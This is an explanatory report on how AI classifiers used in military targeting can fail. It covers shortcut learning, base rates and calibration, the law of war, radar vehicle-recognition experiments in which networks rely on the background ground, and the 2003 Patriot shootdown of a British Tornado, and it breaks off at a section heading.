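# Correlation, context and error when AI is used in military targeting

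## What a targeting classifier computes, and what the decision needs

Military targeting means choosing what or whom to attack and matching a weapon or other response to that choice. Armed forces use artificial intelligence programs to pick out vehicles in aerial images, sort aircraft into types, score people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of suspected fighters, and propose targets for military staff to consider. Many of these programs are classifiers, which assign an input, such as an image or a phone record, to a category, usually with a score.

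Suppose a program marks a shape in a drone's video and prints "vehicle, 92%" beside it. The number measures how closely the pixels resemble those labelled "vehicle" in the program's training data. An officer deciding on a strike also needs to know whether enemy forces own or use the vehicle, whether destroying it would gain anything today, who is inside or next to it, and whether the crew is trying to surrender. These facts are the signal's context, because they lie outside what was measured and determine what it means. The 92% includes none of them, and a better camera that raised it to 99% would not add any. The detection still has some value, since the officer must know a vehicle is there before asking whose it is.

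### How training picks its signals

Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled by category, and some of those labels may be wrong or out of date. The program assigns a category to each example, a formula measures how far its answers are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce the error. This cycle repeats many times. Nobody gives the program a definition of a vehicle. If a patch of background helps to lower the error, the adjustments increase the weight on that patch just as they would on a gun turret.

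*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to use position. Shape would also have worked on the training set, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data distinguished the rule the researchers intended from the others.

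In that example, position has a spurious correlation with category, meaning that the two are statistically linked in the data but position does not make the thing what it is. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to rely on because it was enough to score well in training. The best-known cases involve ordinary photographs, such as a model that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a medical case closer to the military problem. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals new to it. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. The hospital was a confounder, a factor that influences two others and so makes them appear linked. It determined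 which token appeared on the scan and, through the patients it took in, how likely the disease was.

Ordinary testing tends to miss such faults. Developers usually split one collection of data at random, training on one part and testing on the other, so both parts share the same accidental patterns. The faults appear only under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. Such shifts are common in war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its review of AI for operational commanders that these systems are prone to fail in settings meaningfully different from their training data, and adds that combat data is scarce. An army may therefore lack the data from a second battlefield that it would need to test for these faults.

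Bigger datasets have not solved the problem. Geirhos and colleagues predicted this in 2020, arguing that large datasets contain systematic biases too. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026) is still motivated by models that exploit such signals and fail when the correlation changes. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, published a month later, described an automatic search for spurious correlations inside a vision model trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and showed examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". Examples from two classes in one model don't establish how common the fault is, but they show that researchers are still finding it in widely used kinds of model.

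*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) reviews several ways to counter shortcut learning: training to reduce the error on the group of examples where the model does worst instead of the average error, penalising a model for using signals that work only in some environments, and masking the background, which improved results on unfamiliar data in earlier work. The worst-group method requires someone to mark which examples each shortcut affects, so they must already suspect the shortcut. Masking removes misleading background such as grass, but it also removes context that the targeting decision needs, such as a museum behind a tank.

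### A worked example: the dirt road

In a hypothetical example, an army trains a classifier on photographs of 500 hostile and 500 civilian vehicles. 90% of the hostile vehicles were photographed on dirt roads, compared with 10% of the civilian ones. The classifier learns to label vehicles on dirt roads as hostile and those on paved roads as civilian. The army then uses it in a farming district where 10% of hostile vehicles and 90% of civilian vehicles are on dirt roads.

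| | Hostile, on dirt | Hostile, on paving | Civilian, on dirt | Civilian, on paving | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Farming district | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The vehicles look the same as before and the program has not changed. It now flags 450 farmers and passes over 450 hostile vehicles.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, devised a notation that shows the weakness of the rule. The ordinary conditional probability P(hostile | dirt road) is the share of vehicles found on dirt roads that are hostile. In the training data, 450 of the 500 vehicles on dirt roads were hostile, so the value is 0.9. P(hostile | do(dirt road)) is the share that would be hostile if someone put every vehicle on a dirt road. Moving a vehicle does not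 change whether it is hostile, so 500 of the 1,000 vehicles would still be hostile, and the value is 0.5.

A confounder could have produced the gap. Suppose half the photographs came from a hill district where every road is dirt, and 450 of the 500 vehicles there were hostile. The other half came from a town where every road is paved, and 50 of the 500 vehicles were hostile. District then influences both the road surface and the chance of meeting the enemy. If the hill roads were paved, nine in ten vehicles there would still be hostile. If every road in both places were dirt, the overall hostile share would still be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

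For predicting whether a vehicle is hostile, 0.9 is the right figure as long as the next thousand vehicles come from the same mixture as the last. A signal can be good evidence without being a cause. The "do" figure is still useful as a warning. Because the road has no effect on hostility, the 0.9 depends entirely on how vehicles were distributed at the time of the photographs, and it can change without notice. In the farming district, P(hostile | dirt road) is 0.1, while P(hostile | do(dirt road)) is still 0.5. An enemy who guesses the rule can also defeat it by taking the paved road.

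### What a score is worth

The example also shows that a program's stated confidence can be accurate in one setting and wrong in another. Calibration is the match between a program's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a program is well calibrated, nine in ten of the cases it labels with 90% confidence are correct. A program that printed "hostile, 90%" for every vehicle on a dirt road would be perfectly calibrated on the training photographs, but in the farming district it would print the same 90% and be right one time in ten. Calibration therefore depends on both the program and the population, and anyone who quotes it for a new theatre of war has to measure it there.

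The rarity of true targets causes a separate difficulty, even for a classifier that has learned sound signals. Users mostly want to know the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are true targets. Precision depends on the base rate *b* (the share of true targets in the population searched), the detection rate *d* (the share of true targets flagged), and the false positive rate *f* (the share of non-targets flagged).

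precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator counts the correct flags and the denominator counts all flags. When *b* is very small, the term (1 − *b*) × *f* makes up most of the denominator, because even a small percentage of a very large innocent population is many people. For example, suppose a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000 detects 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy. Among 100,000 people, it flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 999 who are well, so its precision is about 9%, even though it classifies 99% of people correctly. The same arithmetic applies to any search for a few people in a large population.

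### From detection to strike

A classifier's score enters a longer process, and its effect depends on the stage at which it enters. Detection establishes that something is there. Identification determines what it is and whose it is. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Approval is the decision to order the attack, made by someone with the authority to do so. The strike follows, and staff then assess the damage. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe similar steps and note that they usually run in a cycle. Planners return to earlier stages as new information arrives, and against a moving target the stages may take only minutes.

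A decision support system is software that analyses information or recommends targets while a person formally decides. Militaries have long used programs with fixed rules, which always give the same output for the same input. One example is a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn from data. According to Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, the present and near-future uses of these learning systems are mainly finding and ranking targets, supporting the attack itself, and assessing it afterwards.

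An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not use AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun say that autonomous weapons and decision support differ in practice in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas if decision support makes the same mistake, someone must first believe the output and act on it. That step is a safeguard only when the person has the time and the means to disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this safeguard, and so does a fast tempo of attacks. If the operator approves every output, the support system works in practice as an autonomous weapon.

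The same equipment can also change category when its mode changes. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), no one in Washington can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

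The Pentagon approved revised targeting principles in April 2026 but did not publish them. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the text. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, their report carried by NDTV, quotes a passage about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible because the passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, while the official was describing current practice.

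### What the law of war requires

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, starts from the principle of distinction. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises it in its casebook, attackers may aim only at combatants and other fighters, civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

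A camera can record an object's location and sometimes its nature. Purpose and use depend on what people intend to do with the object or are already doing with it, which a picture often can't establish. The reference to current circumstances matters just as much for software trained on older data, because a building that met both tests last year may no longer meet either.

The definition appears in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Some of the states whose wars feature most in debates about military AI are not parties to it. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States and Iran signed but did not ratify it, and Israel did not sign. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* explains that a similar definition exists in customary law, which binds all states, including these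 three.

In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and to presume that a place normally devoted to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving military action. The American position has shifted, as Lawfare shows by comparing the 2016 and 2023 versions of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. The 2016 version said customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status, but the 2023 version tells commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. How much has changed is debatable. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a West Point commentary whose subtitle calls the presumption a misnomer, points to a footnote that qualifies it.

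A classifier with two categories doesn't start from a presumption. It returns whichever category scores higher, so a score of 51% produces the label "hostile" just as 99% does, unless its designers set a stricter threshold or add an "unknown" category. The people who set that threshold decide how much doubt is tolerable, and the treaty specifies no percentage.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions, which include verifying that the target is a military objective, choosing means and methods that keep civilian harm down, and calling off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Department of Defense drew attention to a new section on verifying targets when it announced the 2023 manual. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated,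 though there is no common unit for comparing the two. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that decision support can help to protect civilians but worries that it will reduce the judgement to arithmetic, as militaries had already done with numerical cutoffs for civilian deaths. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law allows people to use automated tools in making these assessments and that there is a limit to how far they may rely on them, but where that limit lies is still in dispute.

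### Three kinds of failure

Between a score and a lawful decision, three different things can go wrong, and they call for different repairs.

The classifier may rely on the wrong signal. In the dirt-road example, the army asked a sensible question and the labels were accurate, but the program based its output on the road. A test on vehicles from another district would reveal this, and more varied training data might fix it.

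Alternatively, the program may measure a proxy for the wrong thing. A proxy is something measurable used in place of what one wants to know, as phone use can be used to infer membership of an armed group. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists that include a person because data on his daily habits correlates with that of other *suspected* targets. A classifier trained on such labels could match them perfectly and still reproduce only the suspicions, including the mistaken ones. Testing it against more of the same labels would not reveal those mistakes. Even membership may not settle whether an attack is lawful, because an organisation that fights may also employ people who do not. More data of the same kind would not solve these problems. Somebody has to choose a better thing to measure, or acknowledge that the score provides less information than the decision requires.

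Finally, the signal and the proxy may both be sound while a fact that changes their meaning is missing. For example, a program may correctly recognise an enemy truck by its shape when a medical team took the truck over an hour ago to carry the wounded. Better truck recognition will not reveal that change. Avoiding the error requires a fresh look or a different source, and someone with the authority to stop the strike because of what it shows.

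These mistakes don't require software. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Human analysts can make all three mistakes too, by taking a familiar setting as proof, treating association with a group as membership in it, or relying on an outdated map. A wrongful strike by a force that has a classifier is therefore weak evidence against the classifier until investigators know what the program produced, who saw it, and what they did next.

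## Radar images: recognising a vehicle by the ground around it

Researchers can test in a laboratory which signals a classifier relies on by hiding part of every picture and seeing how the score changes. For military targets, the clearest tests use radar pictures of vehicles. The story of a network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a history of the story, finds contradictory versions from the early 1990s onwards but no original report. It suggests that the story grew from a remark the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled making at a talk in the 1960s, that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

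### What a radar picture contains

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radio echoes. An aircraft, drone or satellite sends microwave pulses towards the ground as it moves, and software combines the echoes from along its path as if one long antenna had received them. This gives finer detail than the radar's actual antenna could. SAR works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and in bad weather because its wavelengths pass through cloud.

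The brightness of each spot in a SAR picture shows how strongly it reflected the radar pulse. A vehicle usually appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocked the pulse. The grass, soil or trees around the vehicle, which radar engineers call clutter, appear as a grainy texture. The picture changes with the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. On level ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a radar shadow about 9 metres long at 15°, but only about 1.4 metres at 60°.

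*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes automatic target recognition as detection, which finds a target, followed by classification, which decides its type. The experiments below mostly test classification, using small cut-out images that each contain one vehicle, so something else has already found the vehicle.

### The grass in MSTAR

The standard test for this task is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images released in the 1990s by two American military research bodies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It covers ten vehicle types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR, although modern networks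 score about 99% on it.

The test is easier than that figure suggests. Researchers usually train networks on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test them on images taken at 15°. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) points out that both sets show the same individual vehicles, down to their serial numbers. Both sets also show the same ground, a discovery that *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) credits to Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and to Schumacher and Schiller in 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images, and they warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. Military researchers were well placed to hear this warning, because Schumacher also co-wrote *Ground Target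 Automatic Recognition by Radar* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008), the final report of a NATO group in which specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organisations evaluated recognition algorithms.

It is not obvious why grass should reveal the type of a tank. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found part of the answer in the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it:

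ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(mean vehicle brightness / mean clutter brightness)

A vehicle four times as bright as the grass has a ratio of about 12 decibels. In MSTAR the ratio differs between vehicle types, and the differences are nearly the same in the training and test images. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of vegetation affect its echo, so one stretch of grass can differ from another. A network that learns which brightness and texture of grass went with which vehicle will still identify the vehicles correctly in the test images. It is hard to say why each type ended up with its own sort of grass because, as Shaya notes, the collection details that might explain it are not public.

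Li and colleagues also measured how heavily networks relied on ground clutter. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players were the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. The researchers blanked out these regions in every combination, recorded the network's score for the correct vehicle type each time, and credited each region with the average difference it made. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total, and in four of them it counted for more than the vehicle did. Choosing the network with the highest test accuracy, ConvNeXt-Tiny at 98.2%, would have meant choosing the one that relied most on clutter.

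To check the explanation, the same researchers randomly rescaled the clutter's brightness so that the ratio no longer indicated the vehicle's type. The clutter's share fell, which supports brightness as one cause. But networks with many adjustable numbers still used the clutter, because rescaling doesn't change its texture.

### Hiding the vehicle

Shaya repeated the test with a newer network, and then on newer data. The network, ConvNeXt-Small, had already learned general visual features from ordinary photographs. Shaya trained it separately on four versions of the images: the full picture, the picture with a blank square over the vehicle, only the square containing the vehicle, and a map showing only where the blank square lay. Shaya used the map, which contains no radar image, to test whether a vehicle's position in the frame gives away its type. Within each test the square was the same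 size for every vehicle, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Training and test images were masked the same way. Shaya ran every version from three random starting points, or seeds, and averaged the results.

The newer data came from ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR. A drone imaged 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special-purpose vehicle in five settings: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The researchers placed the vehicles off-centre in the images. They criticised MSTAR for showing only one kind of scene and for its false link between target and background.

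| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the mask only | not needed | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

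On MSTAR, the blank square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-pixel image. The vehicles are only about 40 pixels across, according to Dong and colleagues. The network identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time from the remaining 16-pixel frame. A smaller square, which left more ground visible close to the vehicle, raised this only to 74.9%, so the useful information was spread through the background clutter. A small network not previously trained on photographs was correct 61.8% of the time from the 16-pixel frame.

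The 73.3% measures how well a network can identify the vehicle from the ground alone. It doesn't show how much a network relies on the ground when given the whole image, since the square around the vehicle gave 98.5% without the rest. The two signals largely duplicate each other, so a network could use either. An experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya summarises, comes closer to measuring which one a network uses. When they removed the clutter from the images given to a network already trained on full images, its accuracy dropped from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). Part of that drop may have occurred because blanked images look unfamiliar to the network. Even so, a network trained on the vehicle alone does very well, while one trained on full images does badly when only the vehicle is left. This suggests that the second network could reach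 high accuracy in training without learning to recognise the vehicle properly.

ATRNet-STAR was meant to be harder, and it is, but a classifier given only the background still scored 63.3%, which is 25 times the rate of guessing. The position map scored 5.2%, so placement explains little of this. The way the images were split probably explains more. The standard test randomly assigns 70% of them to training and 30% to testing. Shaya refuses to make further random splits because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, but the official split is also random. A test image can therefore show almost the same patch of ground as several training images. Having more scenes in the collection did not help much, because every scene appeared in both the training and test sets.

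### Moving to new ground

Liu and colleagues also supply a version of the test that uses different scenes for training and testing. The network trains on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and is then tested on the same types in the city, at the factory and in woodland. In Shaya's run, the full-image network scored 96.8% on images held back from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. With the ground hidden, it scored 30.8% in the new scenes. The score improved in all three, though least in the woodland.

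A network can do better when the ground is blanked out of its images, because it can't learn misleading links between the ground and the vehicles. This kind of classifier adds up evidence for each category and returns the category with the largest total. Suppose the echoes from a truck contribute 5 points to "truck" and 3 to "bus". In the training scenes the buses happened to stand on rough ground, so the network also learned to add 4 points to "bus" whenever the ground looks rough. On a rough factory yard, the truck now loses by 5 points to 7. If the ground is blank in both training and use, the network never learns the extra rule, and the truck wins by 5 to 3. These point values are invented, but the real background-only results, 75.6% on the training scenes and 6.9% on new ones, fit this mechanism.

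The drop in accuracy in new places also helps answer an objection to the masking tests. A long shadow may extend beyond the blank square, and shadows carry information about a vehicle's shape. Heiligers and Huizing reached 77% accuracy on MSTAR from shadows alone. But a shadow's outline should remain at least partly useful in a new place, and accuracy from the background fell almost to guessing. This doesn't rule out shadows completely, because buildings and trees hide some of them in the cluttered scenes.

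Removing the ground recovered 8 percentage points out of a loss of 74, so most of the failure either has another source or survives the masking. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle only 45, so roughly two thirds of the "vehicle only" picture still lay outside the box. Nearby objects also change the vehicle's own echo in the dataset's city, factory and woodland scenes. They cast radar shadows over vehicles, and tall ones produce echoes that overlap the vehicle's. A mask around the vehicle cannot undo either effect. The training set for this test is also a quarter of the size of the test set, and its bare-soil images cover only 11 of the 40 types.

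The result holds across different networks. In the benchmark that Liu and colleagues published with the data, ten methods scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the same change of scene. Some other changes lowered scores far less. When the networks were trained on one radar frequency band and tested on another, the best still scored 89.2%. So "unfamiliar conditions" is too broad a warning to be much use to a commander, who needs to know which condition has changed.

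### A network trained on radar from the start

ConvNeXt might rely on the ground around a vehicle because it was first trained on photographs, which have colour and outlines. A network first trained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle itself. SARATR-X is a foundation model, meaning that its developers trained it on a large general collection before it was adapted to a particular task. They used about 180,000 radar images, hiding parts of them and training the model to fill in what was missing.

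Shaya ran the same tests on the network with specialised training. With the full image, it matched ConvNeXt almost exactly, scoring 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored higher than ConvNeXt for every seed, by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR. In the new scenes it scored 16.8%, rising to 26.1% when Shaya hid the ground. Specialised training had made the network better at recognising a vehicle from the ground around it, but this could not be detected from the ordinary test score.

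Shaya suggests that this may be because filling in hidden patches teaches a network a great deal about the texture of terrain, which makes up most of a radar image, but did not test the idea. The comparison covers only one foundation model and one way of adapting it. In the official benchmark, SARATR-X scored 19.5% when the scene changed and ConvNeXt scored 16.5%, so which one does better depends on how each is trained. Neither score would be acceptable for identifying a target.

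### A different viewing angle

The angle at which the radar looks down can also change between training and use. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken at some depression angles and tested them at others, keeping the number of training images fixed at 230 per vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that angle.

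Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. Tested at 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, and one trained at both 30° and 60° scored 71.3%. Spreading the same number of images over 15°, 30° and 60° lowered the score to 66.6%, because the angle that mattered most had fewer images. A larger total number of images might change this.

Changing the viewing angle had seemed to matter less in tests on MSTAR. Dong and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images taken at 17° and got 96.4% at 30°. But the network had to distinguish only four vehicle types, because only four of MSTAR's ten have images at 30°, and all the images were taken on grassland. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which has 40 types, the best network trained at 15° scored 63.2% at 30° and 21.3% at 60°.

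Real recognition systems usually compare an image with a library of reference images, and these libraries have gaps. An army can photograph its own trucks from every angle but may have only a few views of an enemy's newest vehicle. Shaya simulated this by giving a network images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of the other 10 types only at 15°. When tested at 60°, the network recognised those 10 types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no 60° images of any type. Adding 60° images of the other 30 types therefore made the network worse at recognising these 10.

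The network had learned another shortcut, because every training image taken at 60° showed one of the same 30 types, and it came to treat the look of a steep view as evidence for those types. It assigned 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles to one of those 30. If it had spread its wrong guesses evenly over all 40 types, about three quarters of the errors would have fallen among the 30. It recognised the 30 covered types 68.6% of the time at 60°, so a user who checked it on familiar vehicles would have had some reason to trust it. For a targeting officer, this fault is worse than a low score, because the network returns the name of a known vehicle instead of "unknown".

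This problem can be fixed without a better network. The radar's angle is known for every image, so Shaya proposes that the software compare it with the angle of the nearest library entry for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

### Attempts to make networks ignore the ground

The most direct fix is segmentation, which means outlining the vehicle and discarding everything else or giving it less weight. On MSTAR this hardly reduces accuracy, and Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% from the outlined vehicle alone. When the scene changed in ATRNet-STAR, the best of the ten published methods was HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as part of its training. It scored 33.6%, about twice ConvNeXt's score in that benchmark. Its advantage was largest in woodland, where it scored 27.6% and no other network using the same brightness images exceeded 7%. Segmentation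 clearly helps, but HDANet still got about two answers in three wrong. Shaya's masks also relied on boxes that people had drawn around the vehicles. In use, software would first have to find the vehicle in the clutter.

Another approach is to swap the background, pasting each vehicle onto many different patches of ground during training so that the ground stops predicting the type. Geng and colleagues, whom Shaya cites for this method, report that accuracy on MSTAR falls to between 50% and 60% when the test images get new clutter. This is stronger evidence that the problem needs fixing than that swapping backgrounds fixes it. A pasted vehicle also lacks the overlapping echoes and partial shadows of a real woodland, and Liu and colleagues warn that simulated obstructions do not look like the real ones in their data. Shaya leaves it to later work to test which of these methods performs best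 when the scene really changes.

Causal regularisation tries to build the distinction into the training. Dong and colleagues treat the background as a confounder and aim to estimate P(type | do(vehicle features)) instead of P(type | vehicle features), using the same "do" notation as in the dirt-road example. In practice they attach a second network that assigns a weight to each feature the first one extracts. The weights are supposed to strengthen features of the vehicle and suppress those of the ground. Training then minimises a combined error:

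total error = ordinary classification error + λ × classification error after reweighting

The number λ sets the weight of the second term, and 0.1 worked best. On MSTAR's standard test, the method raised the accuracy of four networks by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points. It also raised recognition of unfamiliar variants of the T-72 tank from 90.9% to 94.0%.

These gains are real, but they don't show that the networks stopped using the ground. The test images had the same kind of grass behind the vehicles as the training images, so a network could improve its score by making better use of the grass. The formula also doesn't identify which features belong to the ground. Both terms reward correct labels, and on MSTAR the ground helps to predict the labels. The method would need to pass a test on new backgrounds to justify its name.

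Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Causal Inference Framework for SAR Target Recognition*, tested their method on unfamiliar backgrounds. It estimates how much the background contributed to a prediction and subtracts that contribution, and it adds no trainable components. They report that it improved several existing networks. They used two datasets, MSTAR and SAMPLE, which pairs real images with simulated ones and includes some of the MSTAR vehicles. In 2025, the builders of ATRNet-STAR wrote that they had found no good method for handling changes in scene and viewing angle.

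### From public images to military systems

None of these experiments involved a weapon, and none of the studies reports harm from a network that mistook the ground for a vehicle. All the images of military vehicles come from MSTAR, while the evidence on new scenes comes from images of civilian vehicles. Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single author, but its code is public. Its MSTAR result agrees with two decades of earlier work, and its scene-change result agrees with the official benchmark. The findings on SARATR-X and incomplete libraries do not yet have support from other work.

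Armed forces may have much better systems. They hold classified images, can combine several passes over the same vehicle, and can use details of the radar echo that Shaya left out. They may also have worse problems, because enemy vehicles are hidden, unlike vehicles parked for measurement. Outsiders can't tell which applies. A defence ministry could find out by running the background-only and vehicle-only checks, which take only two extra training runs, but it would still have to establish whose vehicle the system had recognised.

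## Air defence: classifying aircraft by how they fly

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait as it returned from a mission in Iraq. The pilot and navigator died. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so flies straight at an air defence battery's radar.

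Patriot classified the jet using rules that people wrote and programmed into the computer, not machine learning, so training data could not have introduced a shortcut like the grass in MSTAR. The case is relevant because the rules used flight profile, the way an object moves through the air, as a proxy for hostile intent, which radar cannot measure even when it detects an object descending towards it.

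### One minute to decide

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries. The Tornado was the second of a pair heading for Ali Al Salem air base, and it was following the published speeds and heights for the return. The pilot had just begun his descent.

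The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system began to track the jet. The software compared the track with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide. One was the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) radio signal, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. The battery sent the signal and received no answer. The descending Tornado met the criteria, and the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.

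The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their main task was to protect ground troops from missile attack, but their rules of engagement also allowed them to fire in self-defence. The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is an anti-radiation missile, and the crew could not tell from the symbol whether it was one.

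### The facts that did not reach the crew

A single IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown. The Board concluded that an answer in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have stopped the software from classifying the jet as a missile. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working. The Tornado's had passed a check on the ground before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the appropriate times in flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for aircraft returning without a working IFF, but the crew could not use them without knowing that theirs had failed.

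All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because its poor communications had made them hard to obtain. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But they would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and a complete power failure would have disabled both modes.

The crew also lacked the fullest available picture of nearby air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters. The Board believed that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The planners who wrote the return procedures could also have helped by routing aircraft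 with the positions of the Patriot batteries in mind.

Information about the threat from Iraq was also available before the war, and the Board said that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on that threat. The crew's training likewise concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. However, tighter criteria could miss a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

The American investigation put more weight on the fault in the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF and said the crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the Board's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more complete. A missing IFF reply removes one reason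 to think an aircraft is friendly, but it doesn't show that the aircraft is a missile. The Tornado could be classified as one only because the criteria were broad enough to include a descending aircraft that sent no reply.

### Two friendly jets in 41,000 flights

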